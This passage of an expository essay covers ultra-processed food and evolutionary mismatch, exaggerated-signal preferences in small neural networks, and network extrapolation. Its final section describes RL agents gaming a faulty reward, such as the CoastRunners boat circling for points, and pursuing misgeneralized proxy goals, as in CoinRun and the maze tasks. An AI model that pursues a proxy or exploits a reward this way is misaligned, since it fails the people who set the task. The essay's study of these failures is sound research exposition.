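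People ate 369 kcal a day less on the slow diet (95 per cent confidence interval 221 to 517). The effect did not fade over the two weeks, and how much people liked the food did not explain it. Fat supplied 22 per cent of the energy in the slow diet and 33 per cent in the fast one, but there was no sign that this difference accounted for the result. Body weight did not change, though people lost 0.43 kilograms of fat on the slow diet. *The sustained effect of texture-based eating rate on food intake*, an 11-day trial from 2026, also found that people who eat less because texture slows them down do not make up for it later.

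The texture effect is strikingly large, about three-quarters of Hall's 508 kcal, given that tastiness played no part in it. We can't simply subtract one number from the other, since the people and the foods differed. But softness seems a strong candidate for the cue, or rather for the absence of one. Most wild food needs chewing, which takes time, so a body that relied on a slow signal to stop eating would have got it early enough. Food that needs little chewing lets people finish before the signal arrives. This explanation doesn't require an ancestral appetite for softness.

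Hall designed a further trial to pull density and hyperpalatability apart, as Hall (2024) describes in lecture slides. It compares four diets for a week each, with equal macronutrients, fibre, sugar and sodium:

| Diet | Energy density of solid food | Hyperpalatable foods |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | low | few |
| Ultra-processed A | high | many |
| Ultra-processed B | high | few |
| Ultra-processed C | low | few |

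The difference between A and B is the effect of hyperpalatable foods, in Fazzino's sense, at a constant energy density, and the difference between B and C is the effect of density. If people still ate more on C than on the minimally processed diet, something else about processing would have to be responsible. CenterWatch's *Effect of Ultra-processed Versus Unprocessed Diets on Energy Metabolism*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists 200 participants and an estimated completion date of December 2025. Hall's group does not seem to have published the full results yet, and until it does, how much palatability contributes to overeating remains a guess.

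A trial at Virginia Tech tested whether two weeks of ultra-processed food change appetite. *The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025) describes diets with either 81 per cent or no ultra-processed food, in amounts that kept people's weight steady, followed by a buffet. SciTechDaily's *Ultra-Processed Foods May Be Rewiring Young Americans To Overeat* reports that the researchers matched the diets on 22 characteristics. Overall, the 27 participants, aged 18 to 25, ate no more at the buffet after the ultra-processed diet. Only those aged 18 to 21 ate more. SciTechDaily's headline relies on this subgroup result, which is weak evidence in a study of 27 people.

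### What eaters get right

Jeffrey Brunstrom, a psychologist at Bristol, has done the most to question the mismatch account's tendency to treat people as easily fooled. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?* (2022) reanalyzed the meals from Hall's ward and concluded that people are sensitive to calories in energy-rich meals. If they instead ate roughly the same weight of food whatever was in it, richer food would always mean more calories.

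According to the 2026 texture trial, however, people compensate poorly when researchers covertly change how rich a meal is. Both findings can be true. People may recognize a rich dish by its look, taste and past effects, and take less of it. When researchers add energy without changing those signs, the signs become unreliable, which is an example of proxy decoupling.

Brunstrom and colleagues then used the same ward data to examine what people chose within each meal. On the unprocessed diet, participants ate 57 per cent more food by weight, excluding drinks and snacks, but took in 330 kcal a day less. Fruit and vegetables made up about half of that weight. Brunstrom's group proposes that people trade off calories against vitamins and minerals, and that eating plenty of low-calorie produce for its nutrients leaves less room for other food, an effect they call "micronutrient deleveraging".

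They also measured how evenly a meal's energy came from carbohydrate and fat. If x is the share from carbohydrate, counting only those two, then

blend index = 1 − |2x − 1|,

which is 0 for pure fat or pure carbohydrate and 1 for an even split. The ice cream above has 96 kcal from carbohydrate and 99 from fat, so x is 0.49 and its index is 0.98. An apple scores close to 0. The dishes people ate at ultra-processed lunches averaged 0.65, against 0.43 at unprocessed ones. People assembled fairly even blends on both diets by combining foods, but on the unprocessed diet they had to do the combining themselves. Meals with a more even blend also tended to be larger in calories, which fits DiFeliceantonio's bids.

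The vitamin argument is itself a mismatch hypothesis. Fruit and vegetables provide vitamins with few calories, but manufacturers also add vitamins to ultra-processed foods, which are high in calories. Newsmax's *Eating Whole Foods Allows More Food, Less Calories* (2026) reports the researchers' example that people on the whole-food diet got most of their vitamin A from carrots, whereas the richest ultra-processed sources were French toast sticks and pancakes. If people do seek out vitamins, fortification lets them get those vitamins without eating the low-calorie foods that used to supply them.

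The evidence for vitamin-seeking is weaker than the evidence for the eating pattern. Brunstrom's team looked for the pattern after the fact, in 20 people. Participants ate 99 per cent of the blueberries and 25 per cent of the side salad, which fits a liking for sweetness at least as well as a search for micronutrients.

The other main contrary evidence concerns dopamine, a signalling chemical in the brain that rises sharply with addictive drugs. Some researchers think hyperpalatable food is addictive for the same reason. Darcey, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable*, gave 50 adults a milkshake high in fat and sugar and scanned them with the method researchers use for drugs. They detected no significant rise in dopamine on average. Responses varied widely between people, and body fat did not explain the differences. Carnell,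 Steele and colleagues (2023), in *Milkshake Acutely Stimulates Dopamine Release in Ventral and Dorsal Striatum*, had found a rise both in people of healthy weight and in patients with severe obesity, but theirs was a pilot study. Most likely, a milkshake raises dopamine in some people, but by much less than a drug does. This is evidence against calling the food a drug, but not against calling it a supernormal stimulus, which only has to be preferred to the natural one, as a gull prefers a dummy egg to a real egg.

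### What a mismatch explanation has to show

*Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (Lloyd, Rao and colleagues, 2024), written in 2012, sets out a standard for claims of mismatch. Such a claim must identify a trait T, the environment E1 in which it evolved, and another environment E2 in which it does relative harm. The paper's model case resembles the mayflies on asphalt. Water insects lay eggs on solar panels, which polarize light more strongly than water does. T is attraction to polarized light, E1 is natural water and E2 is the panel. Experiments support every step of this claim. Researchers measured the polarization, gave insects a choice of surfaces, and made the panels 10 to 26 times less attractive by adding white borders.

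The trait T is harder to identify in human disease. Lloyd and colleagues give the example of atherosclerosis, the narrowing of arteries by fatty deposits. It results from some set of older traits interacting with something in the current environment, and researchers have to identify both. The disease itself is not the trait, since it may never have existed in E1.

The feeding trials have the same gap. They show that people eat more in E2 (a tray of ultra-processed food), but they have not established what T is. It could be a liking for sweet and fatty tastes, extra value placed on fat combined with carbohydrate, a protein target, a slow signal of fullness or a search for vitamins, and each implies a different ancestral story. E1 is also a problem. *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility* requires that the condition be more common or more severe in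 the new environment than in the ancestral one. Researchers usually use present-day subsistence societies as a stand-in for the ancestral environment, while admitting that these societies are not ancestral.

Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, defines mismatch differently, as a change in the environment that stops a trait from producing its selected effect or makes it less able to. The selected effect is whatever the trait did that made selection favour it. Under this definition, whether a cola creates a mismatch depends on the selected effect of a sweet tooth. If that effect was getting energy, a sweet tooth still achieves it when a person drinks sugary cola, and only diet cola creates a mismatch. If it was getting everything ripe fruit provides, both colas do. Lloyd and colleagues don't have to settle what the selected effect was, because they also count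 traits that were neutral or even harmful in E1.

Paul Griffiths and Pierrick Bourrat, in *Integrating evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch* (2023), distinguish evolutionary mismatch from developmental mismatch, in which a cue early in life prepares the body for conditions it does not meet later. A child who develops under scarcity but later has plenty of food could be developmentally mismatched to their diet. This might help explain why people who live near the same shops fare so differently, which a shared evolved appetite does not explain by itself.

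### Harm to health and lost fitness

Lloyd and colleagues usually define harm as lost fitness, but they also accept lost welfare. A disease that strikes late in life may therefore count as a mismatch even if it barely affects the number of descendants. Including welfare matters more for food than for any of the animal cases.

There is fair evidence that ultra-processed food harms health. People on Hall's ultra-processed diet gained weight over two weeks, and surveys link heavy consumption to obesity, heart disease and early death. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* notes that the feeding trials have had only about 10 to 55 participants and lasted between two days and eight weeks, so they are too small and short to measure effects on disease. Blood test results were also mixed. In UPDATE, triglycerides (a fat in the blood) fell more on the minimally processed diet, but LDL cholesterol,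 the harmful kind, fell more on the ultra-processed one.

Nobody has shown that hyperpalatable food reduces reproductive fitness. The nearest thing to a test is a Copenhagen trial by Preston and colleagues, in which 43 young men ate diets with about 77 per cent and about 1 per cent ultra-processed food for three weeks each. *Ultra processed foods linked to more fat gain* reports that the men ended up with about a kilogram more fat mass on the processed diet than on an unprocessed diet with the same calories, and that their reproductive hormones changed. *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* notes that the weight difference came from men losing weight on the unprocessed diet, and that the researchers did not objectively check what the men ate at home. Even a well-controlled change in hormones would not by itself show a change in the number of children.

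Health is also a poor stand-in for reproductive fitness. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, studied the polygenic scores of 409,629 British people. These scores add up many small genetic influences on a trait. Scores that predict better health, more education and higher earnings also predicted fewer children. The study is not about diet, and the pattern reversed among older parents. Still, a trait can be bad for health without selection acting against it. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* argues that researchers have to measure fertility because modern medicine has not stopped selection.

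Some biologists explain obesity without assuming that an appetite for rich food was once useful. *Obesity*, a review of the evolutionary context, doubts that selection ever favoured fatness as a defence against famine. If it had, people should find fat bodies attractive, but studies across cultures find that the most attractive female body is thin. The review prefers the "drifty gene" idea, that genes for fatness spread by chance when selection was not removing them. Budnik and Henneberg (2017), in *Worldwide Increase of Obesity Is Related to the Reduced Opportunity for Natural Selection*, argue that selection has relaxed in recent generations and let such genes accumulate. Across 159 countries, obesity correlated at 0.60 with their index of relaxed selection. The correlation fell to 0.32 when they held calorie intake and inactivity constant in a smaller set of countries, and to 0.24 when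 they also controlled for national income. Obesity has risen steeply within about half a century, or two generations, which is very little time for genes to accumulate. Food seems the more plausible cause of the rise, though genes may help explain who gains the most.

### Makers and eaters

Food companies test versions of a product on panels of tasters, adjust the recipe and sell what does best, so the people who eat the food also shape its design. *The Nutrition Facts of Comfort Foods* describes formulations "unknown outside of industry" that manufacturers built to increase palatability and consumption. Hall and colleagues write only that others have suggested that companies engineer such foods to have "supernormal appetitive properties". Panel testing can find combinations that no theory of taste predicts, much as cuckoos evolved a call that substitutes for that of a whole brood. It also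 changes recipes far faster than selection can change eaters, because a new recipe takes months and a new human generation takes decades. In *Examination of hyper-palatable foods and their nutrient characteristics using globally crowdsourced data*, Jun, Knowles and Fazzino (2025) examined 314,229 foods from 17 countries and found that hyperpalatable ones exceeded the criteria by 70 to 229 per cent.

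Unlike warblers, people can recognise the problem. Brazil's national dietary guidelines advise people to avoid ultra-processed food, and San Francisco has sued its makers. But awareness has not been enough to solve the problem. Dicken and colleagues count 14 government obesity strategies in England since 1992, with little success, and note that many such policies rely on individuals to change their behaviour. This record is discouraging for Barrett's remedy of self-control, although it gives no information about the people who do manage it.

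An alternative, following the solar panel example, is to change the food itself. Forde's slow diet cost 37 euros a day in ingredients and the fast one 36, and people liked them equally, so food that is easier to stop eating need not cost much more or be less enjoyable. But people ate 369 kcal a day less on the slow diet, so a company that switched to such food would presumably sell less.

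## Small neural networks that prefer exaggerated signals

Gulls prefer eggs that are larger and greener than their own, and the preference's past benefit does not explain why it extends to these exaggerated eggs. In the 1990s a few biologists looked for an explanation in small artificial neural networks. An experimenter chooses every example used to train a network and can then test it on any input, whereas nobody can list every object that a gull's ancestors met.

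### Birds on a six-by-six grid

In *Selection of exaggerated male traits by female aesthetic senses*, Enquist and Arak (1993) asked why females of many species choose males with showy, burdensome ornaments. Darwin had credited females with a sense of beauty but had not explained where it came from. Enquist and Arak argued that any mechanism for recognizing signals is inevitably biased, and that these biases may be enough to drive the evolution of long tails and bright colours.

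They used a network to model a female bird's visual system. It had a "retina" of 36 receptors in a 6-by-6 grid, a middle layer of ten cells and one output cell. Every cell connected to every cell in the next layer, for a total of 370 connections. Each connection had a weight, a number that could be positive or negative. A cell multiplied each incoming signal by the connection's weight and added up the results, and its response rose with the total along an S-shaped curve. A response from the output cell meant that the female accepted the male.

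The males were simple patterns of dark squares. Those of the female's own species had tails two squares long, and those of another species had tails one square long. The networks also had to reject random patterns. Down To Earth's *Turning on the sexually fastidious female* describes training that mimics natural selection, in which networks that told the birds apart well were copied with small random changes to their weights.

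After training, the networks accepted some unfamiliar patterns if they looked like the right species. They also responded more strongly to a bird with a longer tail than any in training, although they had not been rewarded for doing so. According to Down To Earth, tails lengthened in the simulations even when a longer tail threatened the male's survival.

Enquist and Arak treated this as the same phenomenon as the supernormal stimuli and peak shifts of real animals. Dawkins and Guilford (1995), in *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?*, doubted the parallel. They argued that such simple networks may differ in important ways from the recognition systems of real animals, so we cannot infer general principles of perception from them.

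### A replication without the effect

Masashi Kamo, Takuya Kubo and Yoh Iwasa of Kyushu University in Japan then rebuilt the network and did not find the effect. They published the study in 1998, and Kamo (2000) includes it in *Neural Network Models in Evolutionary Ecology*. They started from 20 networks with random weights. In each generation, every network saw 150 images: 50 long-tailed birds, 50 short-tailed birds and 50 random patterns drawn from a fixed set of 20. A network gained a point for each long-tailed bird it accepted and lost a point for each other image it accepted. The ten best networks were each copied twice, and every weight in a copy had a one-in-ten chance of a small random change. The process ran for 10,000 generations.

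By the end of training, the networks accepted the long-tailed bird 98.1 per cent of the time and the short-tailed bird 2.6 per cent of the time. They also often accepted a bird with a three-square tail, but significantly less often than the long-tailed bird they had trained on. To detect a smaller shift, the team used grey squares to vary tail length in quarter-square steps. The response still peaked at exactly two squares.

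A network that already accepts 98.1 per cent of its targets has almost no room to respond more strongly, so this measure could miss a mild preference for slightly longer tails, but not a strong one. That limit also does not explain why the response fell at three squares. The replication is good evidence that the bias is not inevitable.

The reason the two studies disagreed is less clear. Enquist and Arak had not described their training in detail, so the Japanese team could only guess. Perhaps the earlier training had stopped too soon, selection had been weaker, or the random patterns had been different. In the preface to his thesis, Kamo calls the earlier result "completely wrong", which goes further than his evidence. The published study says only that the earlier networks might have been imperfectly trained.

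The random patterns are the most interesting possible explanation for the difference from the 1993 result. The team reports that the short-tailed bird could appear on the grid in 16 ways and the long-tailed bird in 48. Those numbers fit a cross of five squares, which looks the same after a quarter turn, and the same cross with a sixth square added to one arm. If that is right, a network could separate the two species by counting dark squares, and a network that did so would score a bird of seven squares higher still. The team chose random patterns of five to eight squares so that counting would not help. When they used patterns of only two squares, the networks accepted a bird with lengthened wings about as often as the correct bird, the closest they came to the 1993 result.

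Counting squares cannot be the whole explanation. In another version, every random pattern had five squares, so counting would have worked, but the networks still responded most to the bird they had trained on.

A further test supports Dawkins and Guilford. The team left four views of the long-tailed bird and one view of the short-tailed bird out of training. The networks accepted the long-tailed bird in the unseen views, but they also accepted the short-tailed bird in the one view they had not been trained to reject. A real female would be unlikely to recognize the wrong species in every position except one. The networks seem to have learned something closer to a list of pictures to reject than the idea of a short tail, so their response to a longer tail is weak evidence about birds.

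### Three explanations of overshoot

One explanation is that selection never acted on responses to signals beyond the natural range. This allows a stronger response to exaggerated signals, but it would equally allow a weaker one, so something else has to determine the direction.

A network can prefer a signal it never met in training because the signal resembles what it learned to accept. In another chapter, Kamo and Iwasa trained networks with 37 inputs, spread over three octaves, to reject noise and accept a single note together with its harmonics, the higher tones at multiples of its frequency that accompany almost every natural sound. They then played pairs of plain tones, which were not part of the training. Of 50 networks, 46 responded more to the pairs that music theory calls consonant. The intervals between the harmonics of a single note are consonant, so the networks had in effect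 met them already. Other networks learned to accept one consonant interval and reject one dissonant interval, with no harmonics to generalize from in the test, and only 55 out of 100 favoured other consonances, which is about what chance would give.

A second explanation is that errors on the two sides of the natural value have unequal costs. Suppose that the right object has the cue value 0 and a response to it is worth 1, while a harmful look-alike sits at −1 and a response to it costs 0.5. Nothing harmful sits on the other side. Suppose also that the animal's response can only be a smooth bell curve of width 1, centred at some value m that selection can move. Its average return, if the animal meets both objects equally often, is proportional to

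e^(−m²/2) − 0.5 · e^(−(m+1)²/2).

This is highest when m is about 0.29. With the curve centred there, the animal's response to the right object is 0.96 of full strength, and its response to the look-alike falls from 0.61 to 0.43. It would respond most strongly to an object at 0.29, which it may never meet. The overshoot is the best that a response curve this wide can do. Sharper perception would reduce it, and with a curve half as wide, the best centre is only about 0.06. A second look-alike at +1 with the same cost would bring the best centre back to 0.

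The third explanation is peak shift, in which the overshoot comes from learning to tell two similar things apart. The psychologist Kenneth Spence proposed in 1937 that an animal learns a bell-shaped tendency to respond around a rewarded stimulus and a tendency not to respond around an unrewarded one, and acts on the difference between the two.

Let the rewarded stimulus lie at 0 with a curve of height 1, and the unrewarded stimulus at −1 with a curve of height 0.5, both of width 1. The response to a stimulus x is

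R(x) = e^(−x²/2) − 0.5 · e^(−(x+1)²/2).

At the trained stimulus, R(0) = 1 − 0.5 × 0.61 = 0.70. To find the peak, set the slope of R to zero, which gives

x = 0.5 (x + 1) e^(−(x + ½)),

and solve by trial: x is about 0.29. There R is 0.96 − 0.22 = 0.74. The response has returned to 0.70 by x = 0.6 and drops to 0.54 at 1 and 0.13 at 2. So the best stimulus is one the animal never trained on, but it beats the trained one by only about 6 per cent, and anything much more extreme does worse.

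The formula is the same as the one for unequal costs, except that x ranges over the stimuli one animal meets, while m ranged over the designs available to selection. In both cases the optimum moves away from the thing to avoid, because the penalty shrinks with distance from it. This makes the two explanations hard to tell apart when a preference is unlearned. When it is learned, the experimenter can move the unrewarded stimulus and see whether the peak moves too.

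H. M. Hanson rewarded pigeons in 1959 for pecking at light of 550 nanometres and gave different groups different unrewarded wavelengths. The pigeons' preference shifted away from the unrewarded wavelength, and it shifted further when that wavelength was closer to 550. In the bell-curve example, moving the unrewarded stimulus from −1 to −2 reduces the shift from 0.29 to 0.11, and at −3 it is 0.02. Zebra finches seem to show a similar shift. Males learn from their parents what each sex looks like, and they prefer a beak colour shifted from their mother's in the direction away from their father's.

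Kamo's team used a diagram much like Spence's to explain why their networks showed no shift. But the difference of two such curves peaks exactly at the trained stimulus only if the negative curve is flat there. Either the S-shaped output made the shift too small to measure, or their networks did not behave like two subtracted curves.

### When more is always better

A bigger problem with subtracting bell curves is that it always predicts that the response will eventually fall off, and for loudness or brightness it often does not. In a 1975 experiment, rats learned to respond to a noise at one of two loudnesses, 78 or 87 decibels, and not to the other. Their response rose from the unrewarded loudness to the rewarded one and kept rising beyond it, whichever loudness was rewarded. Rats rewarded for the quieter noise responded even more to noises that were quieter than that.

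Ghirlanda and Enquist (1999), in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, explained both patterns by looking at the receptors. They described a stimulus s as a list of activities s₁, s₂ and so on, one for each receptor, and measured the overlap of two stimuli by multiplying their activities receptor by receptor and adding up the products:

a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …

Unlike a measure of similarity, the overlap of a with another stimulus can exceed its overlap with itself, if the other stimulus excites the same receptors more. They then ranked stimuli by how much more they overlap with the rewarded stimulus s⁺ than with the unrewarded s⁻:

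d(s) = s·s⁺ − s·s⁻.

In an example with two receptors, s⁻ = (0.4, 0.2) and s⁺ = (0.6, 0.2), where the second receptor registers a constant background. Since d(s) is the overlap of s with the difference s⁺ − s⁻ = (0.2, 0), only the first receptor affects it. The value of d is 0.08 for s⁻, 0.12 for s⁺, 0.16 for (0.8, 0.2) and 0.20 for (1, 0.2), so it keeps rising until the first receptor reaches its maximum. If the reward goes to the weaker stimulus instead, the sign of the difference flips and the weakest possible stimulus ranks highest.

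A change of colour, by contrast, excites some light-sensitive cells more and others less while the total stays roughly constant, because each cell responds most to one wavelength. The response therefore rises to a peak and then falls, and the peak shifts away from the unrewarded wavelength if that is close enough to the rewarded one. The peak should not shift when the rewarded stimulus is a tone and the unrewarded one is silence, and experiments with pigeons find no shift.

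A linear unit, the simplest possible network, computes the same sum. It has one weight per receptor and no S-shaped curve, and each training step adds a multiple of the stimulus to the weights or subtracts one. Its response to a new stimulus is therefore a weighted difference of that stimulus's overlaps with the training stimuli. When receptor activity increases steadily with the cue, the response is a straight line, so if it rises from the unrewarded stimulus to the rewarded one, it keeps rising for more exaggerated stimuli.

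The table compares three rules that give identical responses at the two trained stimuli, −1 and 0. The S-shaped unit is a linear unit whose output passes through a curve that cannot exceed 1.

| Stimulus | −1 | 0 | 0.29 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bell curves | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Linear unit | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1.29 | 1.88 | 2.47 |
| S-shaped unit | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

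Training only on −1 and 0 cannot favour any of these rules over the others. The rules give roughly the same response at 0.29, but at 3 one rule's response has vanished while another's is three and a half times its trained value.

The overlap idea may also explain why ringed plovers preferred white eggs with black spots. If plovers evolved to tell an egg from the sand and gravel around it, they should respond most to an egg that exaggerates the contrast, with light parts lighter than the nest and dark parts darker. Ghirlanda and Enquist predict that plovers should prefer a normal egg to a plain sand-coloured one, and the plain one to a dark egg with light speckles, an order nobody had tested. They admit that the existing experiment is inconclusive because it used only one kind of dummy.

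Their scheme has limits too. It ranks stimuli but does not predict the strength of the response. It fails for tilted lines, which all overlap in the same small region near the middle, although animals respond to tilt much as they respond to colour. It also gets blocking wrong. In blocking, an animal that has already learned that a light means food learns less about a tone presented together with the light. Ghirlanda and Enquist expect that a more realistic account of how the nervous system processes signals from the receptors would handle tilted lines.

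### Networks that do show the shift

Networks given the same training as animals also reproduce the animals' results. Ghirlanda and Enquist (1998), in *Artificial neural networks as models of stimulus control*, trained networks with several layers on the tasks from published animal experiments and found ordinary generalization, peak shift and the effects of intensity. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2007), in *How training and testing histories affect generalization*, found that a simple network they had developed to explain other findings also reproduced how peak shift depends on the order and manner of training, for example on whether the animal makes mistakes while it learns. This answers part of Dawkins and Guilford's complaint, since the networks match real animals on the phenomenon in dispute. It does not justify the word "inevitable", because the animals themselves show a shift under some kinds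 of training and not others.

Kamo then worked with Ghirlanda and Enquist, and they found exaggeration after all. An early version of the work is in his thesis. A signal had ten elements, each with a strength between 0 and 1, and the network had to respond to it but not to a blank whose elements were all 0. The signal's elements started at 0.02, so it was almost blank, and it could mutate. In one version, the network's weights were inherited and evolved alongside the signal. In the other, each generation began with a new random network, which learned the current signal for a limited time before the researchers showed it a mutant.

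When strong signals carried no penalty for the sender, they became highly exaggerated whether recognition was inherited or learned, and with learning every element rose all the way to 1. When strong signals were penalized, they settled at an intermediate strength, and learned recognition produced more exaggeration than inherited recognition if the network had learned for more than about 200 steps. Exaggeration was greatest at 200 to 300 steps and declined with longer learning, because a well-trained network can detect a fainter signal.

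The thesis gives two reasons for the result: strong signals are easier to learn, and a trained network responds more to a signal stronger than the one it learned. Kamo, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *The evolution of signal form*, favored the second reason, response bias. They argue that faster learning cannot drive exaggeration unless senders are related or meet the same receiver again, because a sender gains from the receiver's current response, not from what the receiver learns for next time. The design of the simulation supports them, because the mutant faced a network trained on the original signal and could win only by drawing a stronger response than that signal did.

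The disagreement with the 1998 study therefore looks much smaller. Every change that strengthened the signal here increased its intensity, and rejecting the blank did not require the network to respond less to anything strong. In the bird experiment, the random patterns that the network had to reject had as many dark squares as the bird with the exaggerated tail.

### How larger networks behave outside their training data

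Most modern networks use different units from the S-shaped ones of the 1990s. The most common simple one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its weighted sum if positive and 0 otherwise. A network built only from these units and weighted sums divides the space of inputs into regions and is exactly linear within each. Because there are finitely many regions, an input moving along a straight line eventually enters one it never leaves, and from there the output changes linearly with distance.

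Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that, after ordinary training, the output of a wide network with a single hidden layer quickly approaches a straight line along any direction leading away from the training data. In their experiments, the output was nearly straight just outside the training range. A network that had learned a curve such as y = x² accurately within that range therefore continued along a line beyond it. It extrapolated correctly only if the true relation was linear and the training examples covered enough directions.

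Whether the line goes up depends on what the network learned near the edge of its training data. If the score was still rising there, because the examples included "too little" and "enough" but never "too much", it will probably keep rising, and the network will rate an extremely exaggerated input above every real one.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) seems at first to contradict this. It tested networks on eight datasets of large image and text inputs that differed more and more from the training data, for example because the images were corrupted. The networks' outputs often moved towards a constant, close to the best single guess a network could make for the training data without seeing the input. The paper traces this effect to weaker activity in the later layers. An unfamiliar input matches few learned features, so little signal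 gets through, and what remains comes from the bias terms, the fixed numbers that each unit adds to its sum.

The results are compatible because inputs can differ from the training data in different ways. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling every input exactly doubles the output. A stimulus that intensifies the familiar pattern excites the learned features more strongly, so the response grows. A corrupted image excites them less, so the response fades towards the default. Ghirlanda and Enquist's animals show a similar difference, responding more as a sound gets louder but less when its pitch moves far from the trained tone. An exaggerated cue is, almost by definition, the kind of input that increases the response.

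Many current networks, including nearly all large language models, also contain normalization layers, which limit that growth. In its simplest form, such a layer divides a list of activities by its overall size. The activities (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8), so a tenfold increase in intensity disappears. Raising only one feature, from (3, 4) to (3, 40), gives about (0.07, 1.00), so the result can still shift towards the exaggerated feature, but no activity can exceed 1. A network whose last hidden layer is normalized this way should therefore overshoot by a limited amount.

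### Which designs should overshoot

A network should favor exaggerated signals most when its output has no upper limit, when the cue adds to activity it has learned to weight positively, and when its training included no examples in which the signal was too strong. A linear unit trained on weak and strong versions of a signal meets all three conditions, and a ReLU network often comes close. Reward models, which learn to score text as people would, usually end in a linear unit of this kind.

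With an S-shaped output, the network still ranks the exaggerated stimulus first, but scores it only slightly higher than a strong natural one. This small preference matters much less for a yes-or-no output than when a later step picks the highest score, because then a difference of 0.001 is enough to determine the choice.

Units tuned to a particular value, like the colour-sensitive cells in the eye, should respond most strongly slightly past the trained value, then less and less as the signal moves further away. This shift should occur only if training included a similar signal to reject. A system that learned to tell a tone from silence should not prefer a higher or lower tone.

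A network trained with rejected examples on both sides of the target should not prefer exaggerated signals, or should prefer them only within the range between those examples. Kamo's first networks may be the best illustration, since the random patterns they had to reject made "more dark squares" a bad rule. This training protects only against the kinds of exaggeration that the trainer thought of. The networks that learned to reject random patterns still accepted a short-tailed bird in the one position that the trainers had left out.

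## Trained agents that pursue the wrong goal in new settings

The small networks that preferred exaggerated signals only scored pictures or patterns. A machine learning agent takes a series of actions, like a player in a video game, so a mistaken preference can direct a long run of skilful behaviour. Researchers usually train agents by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward for some of the results, and the training program adjusts its network to make actions that led to reward more likely.

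In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct and serves as the criterion, as fitness does in evolution. The proxy is whatever the agent's behaviour follows.

### A correct reward and a faulty one

The boat-racing game CoastRunners produced a different kind of failure. People play to win the race, but the game also gives points for hitting pylons along the track. In 2016, researchers trained an agent on the points, assuming that the points reflected how well it raced. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells how the agent learned to circle in a lagoon, collecting points, instead of finishing the race. Circling earned the most reward, so the fault lay in the reward.

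An agent with a badly specified reward scores well on that reward while doing something its designers did not want, whereas an agent that has misgeneralized scores badly, in the new situation, on the reward it was trained on (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both failures can happen in one system.

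*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a toy example to show how a correct signal can fail to determine the goal. An assistant learns to book flights by finding weights for price, stops and night travel that reproduce Alice's past choices. Alice's real weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. The assistant happens to learn 1, −5 and 2. The table uses both sets of weights to score one of her past choices and a later choice with invented flights.

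| Choice | Flight | Price | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past | Non-stop, night | 7 | −10 | 9 |
| Past | One stop, night | 4 | −12 | 1 |
| Past | One stop, day | 8 | −13 | 3 |
| Later | Non-stop, day | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| Later | Non-stop, night | 9 | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights pick the flight Alice took, but they lead to different choices later, when the assistant books the expensive night flight. The assistant's examples contained no mistakes, but Alice had always had to fly at night to avoid a stop, so her choices never showed that she minded night flights. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity, in which two goals produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour elsewhere.

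Shah's group also distinguishes goal misgeneralization from incompetence. In goal misgeneralization, the system can achieve the intended goal in the new situation, but its behaviour there fits a different goal. "Goal" here describes behaviour, as when one says that the beetle on the bottle was after a female. The system need not represent a goal internally or want anything.

Langosco's group tried to measure the distinction using paths they constructed in a small grid. They calculated each path's probability assuming that it came from something heading for one particular square, and again assuming that it came from a fixed rule reacting only to the neighbouring cell. A path to the square where the goal used to be was about 8 million times more probable under the first assumption. A path that wandered at random until it hit a memorized route was more than ten times as probable under the second.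 The method needs a list of every possible goal, which is easy to write for a grid but infeasible for most real tasks.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco's group gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, and the best known uses a platform game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The agents trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, and the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

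The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged and jumped their way to the right-hand end, and generally ignored the coin. Levels with the coin elsewhere had p(x) = 0 during training, in the notation used earlier for selection, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. Langosco's group expects training to favour a proxy that is simpler for the network to learn than the real goal, or that gives more frequent feedback.

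The coin may have attracted the agents slightly. They missed it a little less often than the researchers calculated they would if it were invisible and they ran into it only by accident. But when Shah's group repeated the experiment, its agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

When just 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents went for the coin far more often, and increasing the share of such levels helped further. If an agent that always runs right reaches a randomly placed coin half the time, it loses only 1 per cent of the available reward when 2 per cent of levels are like this. That loss is small but consistent, and each agent played at least 200,000 games, since a game lasts at most 1,000 steps.

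The varied training levels do not have to resemble the new ones closely. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins anywhere in the level. Presumably, separating the coin from the wall during training was enough. Kamo's bird-recognizing networks did much worse, failing on the one view that their trainers had left out.

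Other tasks need more variation in training. Langosco's group trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the corner had become an unreliable guide to the cheese.

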